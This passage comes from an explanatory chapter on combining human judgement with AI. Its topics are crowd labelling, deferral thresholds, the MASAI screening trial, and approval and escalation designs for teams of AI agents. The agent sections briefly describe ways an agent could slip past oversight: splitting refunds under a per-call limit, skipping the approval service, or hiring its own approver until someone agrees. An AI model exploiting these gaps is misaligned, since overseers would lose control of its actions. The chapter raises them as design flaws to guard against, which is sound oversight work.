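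However, models can help find the errors. All 66 classifiers that Guo ran on the images got the same 1,892 wrong, and 61% of these had a wrong label. Having people check those images first would find errors more than five times as fast as checking images at random. But someone who builds a difficult test from only the images that models get wrong will also collect label errors.

### Workers who pass the task to a language model

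Someone who earns money by the task can earn more by letting a language model do it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts, and trained a classifier to recognise summaries by ChatGPT. It flagged 21 of the 46 summaries, or 15 with a stricter threshold. Later measurements range from 1% to 84%:

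| Platform and date of the data | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summaries that a language model probably helped to write | 33–46% |
| Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | Survey participants who probably used one | 84% |
| Prolific, July–August 2025 | Survey participants who probably used one | 8% |
| Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% |

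The two figures for 2025 come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). Xu and Malkin gave the same survey to about 50 people on each platform and flagged anyone who repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere or admitted to using a language model. The gap between the platforms is too large to be chance, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Another study found less chatbot use on Mechanical Turk, where chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of its data, and very little sign of it on most other platforms (reported in Retraction Watch, *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026).

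The 1% figure is based on much more data. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their 712,930 submissions on Prolific. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a task, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, since most of these workers also used other AI services, or lower, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least once a week.

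None of these studies was about labelling images, but workers may use assistance even on tasks that only require a click. About half of the assisted submissions in the data from Sehgal and colleagues involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Requesters paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, so workers risked little by using assistance.

Even a fairly accurate model can undo the benefit of asking several people. Suppose a requester pays five workers, and both the workers and the model are right 80% of the time. If two workers submit the model's answer, the majority is right 90% of the time instead of 94%, the same as with three independent workers. If three workers do so, the model's answer always wins the vote and accuracy falls to 80%, the same as with one worker.

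If the model is better than the workers, the labels may improve. Volkov and colleagues conclude that language models alone now outperform crowd annotators without training or expertise. But as Veselovsky and colleagues point out, the requester could then have asked the model directly, probably for less money. The labels would also be useless for checking that model, because they would contain its mistakes.

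Disabling copying and pasting doesn't make people careful. When Xu and Malkin did this for a group on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the participants gave irrelevant or one-word answers. Since a few workers produce most of the assisted submissions, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker's record across many tasks. For images, a designer could also include test questions that popular models are known to get wrong.

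Detecting whether someone used a language model is unreliable, and a person who is falsely accused can lose their pay. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds. Of the 44 who had noticed language models being used, 64% gave an AI-like writing style as a sign, and 39% had rejected submissions.

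### Pay, hidden work and disturbing images

When a program calls on people like functions, the requester sees a price and an answer, but not the person who gave it. In 2013, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman criticised Mechanical Turk for making its workers invisible. They had built Turkopticon, a site where workers could warn each other about bad requesters. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri later called such jobs "ghost work".

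Even requesters who try to pay fairly overlook some of the work, because they count only the time a task takes. Workers also spend time looking for tasks and doing work that requesters then reject. In a 2021 study, Carlos Toxtli, Suri and Saiph Savage followed 100 Mechanical Turk workers and found that unpaid activities took up a third of their working time. Counting that time lowered the workers' median pay from $3.76 an hour to $2.83.

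Some requesters pay much more. Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour, and a study in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) paid £9 an hour. A designer can set a price by timing a few people as they read the instructions and do the task. If a label takes 12 seconds, $15 an hour comes to 5 cents a label, and five labels for each of 10,000 images cost $2,500. If a third of the workers' time is unpaid, the price has to be 7.5 cents a label for them to earn $15 for every hour they work.

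Defenders of these markets reply that people choose the tasks, can stop whenever they like, and may have no better-paid work nearby. In a 2011 study by the economist John Horton, Mechanical Turk workers on average considered online requesters slightly fairer and more honest than employers in their own country. This is a reason not to assume that workers feel cheated. But Horton could only ask people who had stayed on the platform, and even the best job available to someone can pay badly.

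Building a filter for violence or sexual abuse requires someone to label examples of it, which can be disturbing. In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya had labelled such material for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama, for take-home pay of less than $2 an hour. Most of it was text, but a smaller project involved images. Workers described lasting distress. OpenAI replied that the work was necessary to keep harmful content out of its systems. Sama said it had offered counselling, which some workers told TIME was inadequate.

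Asking five people about each image makes this harm worse because all five have to see it. A designer can reduce the exposure by having software remove copies of images that people have already labelled, and by asking for a second opinion only when the first person is unsure. Google researchers reported in 2019 that showing images in shades of grey reduced the emotional effect on reviewers, while blurring them completely made the job harder.

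## Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

A model's mistakes usually cluster in certain kinds of items. If its confidence roughly indicates which items it is likely to get wrong, a program can keep the model's answers to the easy items and defer the doubtful ones to a person. An AI agent that asks before taking a risky action is also deferring, but the arithmetic is easier to see with labels.

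### The deferral threshold

A classifier normally gives each category a probability. If its best answer has a probability of 93%, its chance of error is 7%, provided the probabilities are accurate. The program should defer when the model's expected error cost exceeds the person's fee plus the person's expected error cost:

*p* × *c* > *f* + *h* × *c*

The program sends an item to a person when *p* > *h* + *f*/*c*, where *p* is the model's chance of error on that item, *h* is the person's chance of error, *f* is the person's fee and *c* is the cost of an error. If an error costs $5, the fee is $0.10 and the person errs 3% of the time, the threshold is 3% + 2% = 5%. An item with a 7% chance of model error would cost $0.35 on average if the model decided it and $0.25 if the person did, so the program sends it to the person. At 4%, the model's decision would cost $0.20 on average, so the program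 keeps the model's answer.

If an error costs $50, the threshold falls to 3.2%. It never falls below 3%, however expensive errors are, because below that point the person is more likely to be wrong than the model.

Suppose a model gets 8% of 10,000 items wrong, as in the earlier example, but its chance of error is 2% on 8,000 of them and 32% on the other 2,000.

| Who decides | Errors | Fees | Total cost |
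|---|---|---|---|
| The model, every item | 800 | None | $4,000 |
| A person, every item | 300 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| The model 8,000, a person 2,000 | 160 + 60 | $200 | $1,300 |

The last row assumes that the person gets 3% of the doubtful items wrong, the same as for all items. But items that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If the person gets 10% of the doubtful items wrong, the total rises to $2,000. The designer should therefore measure the person's error rate on doubtful items, since a random sample of all items would underestimate it.

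### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer, often called the reject option, goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between accuracy and the share of rejected items. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises this line of work, in which deferring has a fixed cost and the model answers only if its confidence is at least 1 minus that cost. In the example above, deferring costs $0.25, or 5% of the cost of an error, so the model answers only when it is at least 95% confident.

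Using a fixed cost for asking a person assumes that the person is equally reliable on every item. In the data Mozannar and Sontag used, crowd workers labelled small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and were right on 97.8% of horses but only 91.0% of cats. If asking is free, a model that is 94% sure of its answer should ask a person when the picture probably shows a horse and answer for itself when it probably shows a cat.

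Learning to defer trains a model to make this distinction. Mozannar and Sontag gave a ten-category classifier an eleventh answer, "ask the person". For each training picture, training raises the score of the correct category, and if the person labelled that picture correctly, it also raises the score of "ask the person". With enough data, "ask the person" scores highest whenever the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. Because it can defer, the model can also concentrate on what people are bad at.

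In a test with a simulated person, whose answers came from the crowd workers' real ones, this joint method got 96.3% of pictures right. A method that trained the classifier first and estimated the person's accuracy separately got 95.1%, no better than the person alone at 95.2%. However, the joint method deferred 48% of the pictures to the person, compared with 21% for the other method, so it needed more than twice as much human work. A designer who pays for each answer would have to weigh the extra fees against the gain in accuracy.

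Learning to defer needs a record of the person's answers to items with known labels, and the record goes out of date when someone else takes over. With several experts, the program also has to choose which one to ask. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, propose a method that chooses both the expert and the information to give them, taking into account the cost of each.

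### Asking in order to teach the model

Deferral improves the answer for the item that the person sees. Active learning also sends selected items to people, but it selects those whose labels should most improve the model's later answers on other items. The two methods can therefore select different items. A radiologist's opinion on an unusual scan may be vital for that patient but add almost nothing to the model's later accuracy, because the model may never receive a similar scan again.

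Walmsley, Smith and colleagues tested active learning on old Galaxy Zoo votes in *Probabilistic Morphology through Bayesian CNNs and Active Learning* (2019). They ran each galaxy image through many slightly altered copies of a neural network and asked for votes on the galaxies where each copy was confident but the copies disagreed. A preference model can be used in a similar way to choose which pair to ask about.

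| Question | New galaxies needed, chosen by the program | New galaxies needed, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Is the galaxy smooth or featured? | 256 | 640 |
| Does it have a bar? | 1,280 | 2,048 |

Both columns give the number of galaxies needed to reach the same error. Active learning's advantage over random selection disappeared after about 3,000 galaxies for the easier question and 6,000 for the harder one, perhaps because the network was too small to learn more. Random selection gave the network mostly smooth galaxies, which are common, while active learning gave it more of the other kinds. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues caution that the galaxies most informative for the model aren't necessarily the most informative for science.

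Asking for fewer votes matters because volunteers classify galaxies more slowly than telescopes photograph them. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) estimates that collecting 40 votes on each of its 311,488 galaxies would have taken about eight years. Instead, the project collected at least 40 votes on the galaxies that active learning selected and about five on most others.

In the 2022 round of Galaxy Zoo, a classifier named Zoobot decided which images volunteers would keep seeing. Volunteers first gave at least 40 votes to each of 16,671 images, and the project trained Zoobot on the results. For the other 30,676 images, it then repeated this cycle every week:

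1. Zoobot predicts how volunteers would vote on each image still in use.
2. If it is 90% confident that fewer than 20% of them would choose "features or disk", the project stops showing the image.
3. Volunteers classify the rest.
4. The project retrains Zoobot on all the votes so far.

Pearson and colleagues report that 77.8% of the images left early, after an average of six votes, and that 528 of those received none. Across all images, the average was 14 votes instead of 40, which saved about 800,000 votes. The project calls this active learning, and the votes did improve Zoobot. But the rule kept images because they probably had interesting features, whether or not votes on them would improve Zoobot much, so it worked more like deferral.

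The saving had a drawback that Zoobot's confidence couldn't reveal, because an image can be uninteresting by one standard and still contain what someone else is looking for. The project also wanted to find gravitational lenses, but Zoobot didn't predict answers to the question about rare features, so the rule didn't take those features into account. Volunteers later looked for lenses in 22,587 images that hadn't received a full set of votes. Experts eventually accepted 57 lenses, with varying confidence, and 21 of them turned up only in this second search.

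### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on letting a model decide which cases need more human review comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, although most women screened are healthy. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening.

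In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first examined the images without marks, then switched on marks that showed suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk scores for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

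The interim results, from the first 80,033 women, show how well the score separated the mammograms in the AI group:

| Risk score | Readers | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

For the whole trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without it. The radiologists didn't simply follow the software, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in its highest-risk group.

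Fewer readings might have missed dangerous cancers, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

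Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a significant difference. A cancer counts as missed in these percentages only if it appeared as an interval cancer. The rates above imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. Chance may explain some of that gap. Apart from that, it implies that most of the extra cancers would not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early could save lives, or it could mean treating women for cancers that would never have harmed them. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and that the least aggressive type of non-invasive cancer, which is the most likely to be harmless, was no more common with AI. This favours the view that finding them early helps, but only later screening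 rounds can settle the question.

The trial is good evidence that this arrangement can replace double reading in a similar programme. It doesn't show which part of the arrangement helped, because the AI group had the risk scores, the marks and the new allocation of readers all at once. It used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and the readers were mostly experienced radiologists at a single centre. It also didn't measure the AI alone, so it can't show whether radiologists and AI together did better than either would alone, which such combinations often fail to do.

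The trial also didn't test leaving low-risk mammograms to the software, since at least one radiologist read every image. Dropping the reader for scores from 1 to 7 would have removed another 30,464 of the 46,345 readings in the interim results, but missed six of the 244 cancers. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of past screenings, a similar share of the cancers that radiologists had found (26 of 949) had scores in that range. Lower reading costs don't settle whether that loss is acceptable for patients.

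Other ways of using AI in screening need their own trials. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared AI alone with the first radiologist on 249,402 past Danish screenings. At one setting, the AI flagged 1,292 cancers and the radiologists 1,291, but the AI caught fewer of those found at screening and more of those that appeared later. This suggests using AI as an additional reader, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, but that adds work, whereas the arrangement tested in MASAI reduced it.

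### How deferral fails

An overconfident model keeps items that it should send to a reviewer. If the 8,000 items kept in the earlier example have an error rate of 8% instead of 2%, they contain 640 errors instead of 160 and cost an extra $2,400. Reviewers won't notice, because they never see those items. To detect this, the designer has to check a random sample of the answers that the model kept and compare the actual error rate with the predicted one. In a sample of 400, a 2% rate would mean about 8 errors and an 8% rate about 32. A single checker who is wrong 3% of the time would add about 12 false alarms, so several people should check each item. If the predicted rate is too low, the program can correct it before applying the threshold.

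A model can pass this test and still be overconfident on data unlike its training set, such as images from a new camera. The designer should repeat the test on recent items and separately for each source. A change in the share of deferred items is a warning sign that is easier to monitor. Transpara's makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would score 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% did, so fewer women than planned had a second reader. This doesn't prove that the scores were less accurate, and errors can also rise while the share stays the same. When the data clearly differ, the model may need tuning on new labels. Zoobot had learned from over 100 million votes, but *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1): From images to multiwavelength catalogues* (2025) reports that the project still tuned it on 1.56 million new labels before using it on Euclid's images.

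Deferral can also help one group at another's expense. Mozannar and Sontag tested a system that flagged offensive tweets and deferred some to a simulated reviewer. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other tweets. The gap was 3 points for the reviewer alone, but 45 for the two combined. The designer can find this only by comparing the groups' error rates for the whole system, because testing the classifier and the reviewer separately would have suggested that deferral reduced the gap.

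Even when the right items reach the reviewers, the mix of items affects how they judge. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* compared two sets of decisions about the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. One set came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the other from a study in which radiologists read only these 758.

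| Setting | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study with half cancers | 81% | 67% |
| The same study, with AI support | 75% | 86% |

The radiologists' decisions in the study didn't affect any patients, which may explain part of the difference. But the pattern fits a simple explanation, that people who expect to find cancer look harder and raise more false alarms. Reviewers who see only suspicious cases may come to do the same. Mixing in some ordinary cases with known answers and counting how many the reviewers wrongly flag would show whether this is happening.

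Reviewers who rarely see true positives tend to miss them. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. At that rate, finding one cancer among the mammograms scored 1 to 7 would take about 100 hours. They showed radiologists the scores partly to use this effect, hoping for fewer false alarms on low-risk images and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. They also warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much over time. Overall accuracy won't reveal missed cancers, since a radiologist who cleared all 5,000 mammograms without looking would be right 99.98% of the time. The designer has to count misses among known positives, either by adding some to the queue or by tracing later diagnoses back to images the radiologist cleared.

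## Placing human decisions in a system of AI agents

A classifier that defers one item to a person can move on to the next while it waits. An AI agent often has to stop, because its next action depends on the answer, and other agents may be waiting for its results. The designer of a team of agents therefore has to decide where the work may stop and what has to happen before it continues.

### One request from start to finish

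Suppose an online shop has to recall a lamp it sold for $40. The manager asks a team of AI agents to refund and email everyone who bought one. A planning agent divides the job into tasks. Three working agents search the orders, make the refunds and write the emails, and a checking agent compares the refund list with the orders.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, describe an open-source system that can run most of this. Its planning agent submits the whole list of tasks before any work starts, and notes which tasks depend on which. An ordinary program then starts each task once the tasks it depends on have ended. The separate checking agent follows the advice of Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, that the agent that produces the work shouldn't also judge it. The request might go like this:

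1. The planning agent lists the tasks. The search and the email draft can start at once, but the refunds have to wait for a checked list.
2. The search finds 214 orders. The checking agent removes four duplicates, which leaves 210 refunds, or $8,400.
3. The payments agent calls the refund tool. SemaClaw stops the call before it runs and saves the tool's name, the proposed refunds and the agent's reason.
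4. The manager receives these details in a chat app or on a web page, and can approve, refuse or change the request.
5. The manager remembers sending replacement lamps to 12 of the customers and takes them off the list.
6. SemaClaw makes the other 198 refunds, for $7,920. The payments agent receives the result and carries on.

If the manager refuses, the payments agent receives the refusal as its result and can propose something else. Several agents can wait for answers at once, because each request has its own number, which SemaClaw uses to return the answer to the right agent.

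Agents can also ask for information through the same channel. If the writing agent doesn't know where customers should return the lamps, it can ask the manager, and the reply comes back like the result of any other tool. But an agent might mistake a reply such as "to the warehouse, and please hurry" for approval to send the emails, so the program should send them only after the manager has approved that exact action.

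A pause may last for hours, and the software may restart during it. TurKit programs survived restarts by storing every answer and rerunning from the beginning. SemaClaw instead marks a team's unfinished tasks as interrupted when it restarts. For long waits, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate component that records pending approvals and continues the run when an answer arrives. The facts may also change during the wait. If a colleague has refunded three customers by hand, the approved list is out of date, so the program should check it again before paying.

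### A shared approval service

SemaClaw builds the pause into the software that runs the agents. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a separate approval service for all of an organisation's agents. An agent sends the service its proposed action, the relevant facts and the criteria for approval. The service works out whether a person needs to be involved and, if so, who, how to reach them and what kind of response they should give. It can also decide routine requests automatically.

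The agent then either checks repeatedly for a decision or gives the service an address to deliver it to. Checking repeatedly also works for an agent on a laptop that can't receive messages from outside. The decision may be to approve, reject or defer, and the service records whether a person or a program made it.

With a shared service, the shop can change its refund limit in one place instead of in every agent. But the service can't stop an agent that issues a refund without requesting approval. The payment system could prevent this by rejecting any refund that lacks a matching approval. Cheng and Cheng describe the design but don't report a test of it.

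### Approving the plan or the action

The manager could approve the agents' plan, each of their actions, or both. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system in which the user edits and accepts a plan before the work starts, then approves risky actions one at a time.

Asking a person to approve a plan interrupts them only once and catches misunderstandings early. In a study of Magentic-UI with 12 people, participants often edited the plan to add their own preferences. But a plan to "refund the affected customers" doesn't show that 12 of them have already received a replacement lamp. Approving each action reveals such details, but the person can easily lose sight of the whole, because a single $40 refund looks harmless even if it is the thousandth that day.

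Magentic-UI chooses which actions need approval based on labels its developers gave each type of action. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model judges whether to ask. Half the participants thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though several wanted to approve payments. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no when asked to approve an action. SemaClaw provides one by letting people change the request.

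Reviewing an action afterwards requires a way to undo it, which the designer can sometimes provide. For example, the shop could hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, so that a manager who is watching has time to cancel it.

### Deny, allow, then ask

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends checking every proposed action against rules in a fixed order. The program first blocks any action that a "deny" rule forbids, then lets through any that an "allow" rule covers, and asks a person about the rest.

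| Proposed action | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the order records | Deny: delete records. Allow: any change to the orders folder | The program blocks it |
| Read last month's orders | Allow: read orders | It goes ahead |
| Refund 210 customers | None | The manager decides |

The order in which the program checks its rules matters when an action matches two of them. If it checked the "allow" rules first, it would let an agent delete the order records. The program asks a person by default, so a person also sees any kind of action that the designer didn't foresee.

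Huang and Zhou suggest that people writing the rules consider whether an action can be undone and how much damage it could do. If the rules allow too little, people get so many approval requests that they grant them by reflex. Wang, Li and Tian report in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that a single coding task can trigger dozens of requests. Of the 21 agent systems they examined, all in commercial or public use, 15 asked for approval while running, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 followed written policies.

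Many users stop permission requests by clicking "always allow". Wang and colleagues warn that these permissions accumulate and nothing systematically removes them, so it would be safer if they expired. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approvals of similar actions may show that the system can safely automate them. But repeated approvals may also show that the person has stopped reading the requests, so the designer should have someone else check a sample of the approved actions before automating them.

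### An escalation rule and its weak point

Roitman gives a simple rule for when an agent should ask a person:

ask if *p* < *τ*, or if the action is irreversible, or if its cost is more than *B*

Here *p* is the agent's estimated chance of success, *τ* is the lowest acceptable chance and *B* is the most the agent may spend without asking. If *B* is $500, the payments agent has to ask about the $8,400 of refunds even if it is certain they are correct.

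In *A2H* (2026), an agent also asks a person when it is stuck in a loop or has taken too many steps. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), when an agent's planned action is forbidden, the agent explains this to a person, whereas Huang and Zhou's "deny" rules block the action outright. Asking lets the person make an exception, but they may also approve something dangerous by mistake.

A program can check the cost without relying on the agent's judgement, but the limit has to apply to the whole task. If it applied to each call, the payments agent could make 210 refunds of $40 without any one of them reaching the $500 limit.

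*p* is the weak point because it usually comes from the agent itself. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions whose outcomes were already known, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. When the models had no information about their accuracy, their choices implied too much confidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%).

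The models also differed in how much risk they accepted. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking a human, a model should act only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. Given information about the likely accuracy, GPT-5-mini passed half of its decisions to a human when that accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano passed on half at 91%. GPT-5-mini would therefore usually act with a 65% chance of being right, which is too low, and GPT-5-nano would usually ask even with an 85% chance.

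Giving GPT-5-mini the costs and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to calculate the expected cost before choosing. It then chose correctly almost every time, but its prompt included the prediction's likely accuracy, so it only had to do the arithmetic. Without that figure, it chose correctly about 84% of the time. Newer models may estimate their accuracy better, but a designer should still test the model they plan to use, because larger models in this test weren't consistently better than smaller ones from the same family.

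It is safer to base *p* on evidence from outside the agent. The designer can record how often each type of action has succeeded, or use a separate checker's score. Roitman also suggests looking for signs of trouble, such as an agent that has spent 80% of its budget but finished only 30% of the task.

### Who answers, and what happens if nobody does

The person who answers a request needs the authority to approve the action and enough knowledge to judge it. The shop's manager knows about the replacement lamps, but a payment of $8,400 may need the finance director's approval. When a request arrives, Cheng and Cheng's service looks up who holds the relevant role, so the agents' instructions don't have to change when someone leaves.

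Roitman recommends sending the person the original request word for word, a summary of what the agent has done and tried, the reason for asking and a suggested next step. The program should copy the details of the proposed action from the saved call, because an agent's own summary, such as "refund the affected customers", may leave out both the number of customers and the total amount.

The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers:

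| Response to silence | When it fits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | There is no deadline | Other tasks may stall |
| Ask someone else | The decision is urgent | The substitute may know less about the task |
| Cancel the action | A mistake would be hard to undo | The job remains unfinished |
| Go ahead | The action is easy to undo | Nobody has approved it |

The rest of the team has to respond correctly too. In SemaClaw, a task that fails or times out still counts as ended, so that one failure doesn't block everything else. If the refund task timed out while waiting for the manager, the email task could start, and customers might read that their money was on its way. The email task should start only if the refund succeeds.

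### How many requests one person can handle

Ten agents that each raise six requests an hour produce 60 an hour, enough to fully occupy one person if each request takes an average of a minute to review. The queue still grows, because requests arrive unevenly and the person can't recover the time spent waiting for them. The table assumes that requests arrive at random, that review times vary widely around the average, and that agents work on other things while they wait.

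| Average review time | Share of the person's time | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 75% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 54 seconds | 90% | 8 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 75 seconds | More than 100% | Keeps growing, with 12 more unanswered requests every hour |

The wait for a human decision increases sharply before the person is fully occupied. If a new request arrives every minute on average, lengthening each review from 45 to 54 seconds adds almost six minutes to the wait. Even with 30-second reviews, which occupy the person only half the time, requests come too often to leave much chance to do other work.

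If each of the ten agents stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't grow beyond ten requests. If each review takes a minute, the person would handle about 47 requests an hour, and about two agents would be idle at any moment.

The program should send fewer requests so that people don't hurry their approvals. If requests arrive once a minute and "allow" rules remove half of them, a person can spend a full minute on each of the rest and be busy half the time. The program can also group related questions, as two participants in the Magentic-UI study preferred.

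Another option is to set the confidence threshold according to the time available. *LEASH* (2026) does this for a system that hands uncertain tasks to a stronger agent, and the same method would work with a person. The designer scores past tasks by uncertainty and sets the threshold so that only the chosen share of them exceeds it. Each task should be scored by its most uncertain step, because one uncertain step is enough to trigger a request. If 5% of steps exceed the threshold independently of each other, 64% of 20-step tasks will contain at least one. Irreversible actions shouldn't count towards this quota, or the program might take a dangerous one without asking on a busy day.

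### What human input has added

The clearest measured gain comes from a test with simulated users. Magentic-UI's developers tested it on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that may require web research, calculations or work with files. Its agents completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had extra information about each task, including a person's written plan for solving it.

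The agents asked the stronger model for help in only 4.3% of tasks and the better-informed user in 10%, but these figures understate how much help they received. The simulated users also gave feedback on the plans and supplied an answer when the agents had none, which the better-informed user did in 18% of tasks. That user sometimes revealed the correct answer, despite instructions not to. The test shows that better information helps, but it didn't measure how often a busy person would provide it. The agents also ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

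The study with 12 real people shows what users change, though it didn't measure how much their changes improved the results. Participants stepped in when the agents made mistakes, such as looking up Monday's prices instead of the weekend's. They didn't correct everything they noticed. One participant saw that the agents had taken aquarium ticket prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust the prices anyway.

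Answering an agent's questions may help more than approving its actions. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Vijayvargiya and colleagues that letting agents ask about unclear instructions improved their success by up to 74%. A person reviewing an action can stop a bad one, but can supply a missing requirement only if they can also edit or comment.

Evidence from research agents is thinner. *HLER* (2026) describes an economics research system in which people choose promising hypotheses, review intermediate results and decide whether to continue with a paper. *PaperClaw* (2026) compared a paper that its agents wrote alone with one that a person guided at every stage, and both scored 7.0 overall. Another paper that the agents wrote alone scored 3.0 because they had stopped after a feasibility check and had no results. *PaperClaw* concludes that human guidance mainly helps the weakest runs.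 This is plausible, but the two papers that scored 7.0 were on different topics, and the comparison doesn't show a person rescuing the stalled one.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who contributed to each decision in three experiments on tiny crystal-like structures. More than one participant was involved in 59–68% of error corrections, and about half of all decisions used another participant's input. The participants included both people and AI agents, so these figures don't show how much the people contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without human input.

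### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire strangers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) explains that an agent can search for people by skill, location and hourly rate, then book one through a programming interface. The website holds the payment until the task is complete. RentAHuman resembles Mechanical Turk, except that the requester can be an AI agent and the work may take place in the physical world.

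So far, people seem to post most of the jobs. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) examined 779 listings collected on 31 May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Labels identified the poster as a human on 676 listings and as an agent or bot on 72. More than half of the listings, 404, were already cancelled. Nobody can verify the labels from the public data, but RentAHuman's founder also told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most listings. The RentAHuman homepage advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, but that number is a poor measure of how much work there is.

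Some of the jobs are publicity or art. Pérez Colomé reports that someone in Budapest earned $70 for holding a sign that said an AI had hired them, though a human artist had arranged the job. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, and the listing didn't explain why.

A worker like the one in Porto can turn down a job but can't judge a plan that nobody has explained to them, so hiring someone doesn't replace asking the manager. If an agent could choose and pay its own approver, it could keep looking until somebody said yes. The designer should decide in advance who may approve actions, and should also require approval for hiring a person, since it spends money and may send someone into danger.

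## Replacing the human judge with an AI model

A general-purpose AI model can judge from a description of the goal, without the past human judgements that a preference model needs. For example, a designer can show it two vases, explain what the potter is looking for and ask it to choose, repeating this for as many pairs as necessary. How well this works depends on whether the program uses the choice to steer a search, to label an item or to find out what somebody likes.

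### AI models in place of Picbreeder's users

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder, the website where users bred pictures from each other's published work. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, replaced the users. A session works like this:

1. The model sees 100 pictures from the shared archive and chooses one to continue from, or starts with random pictures.
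2. The program shows it 15 pictures. The model selects one or more as parents, and the program breeds the next 15.
3. After 20 generations, the model publishes one picture and gives it a title.

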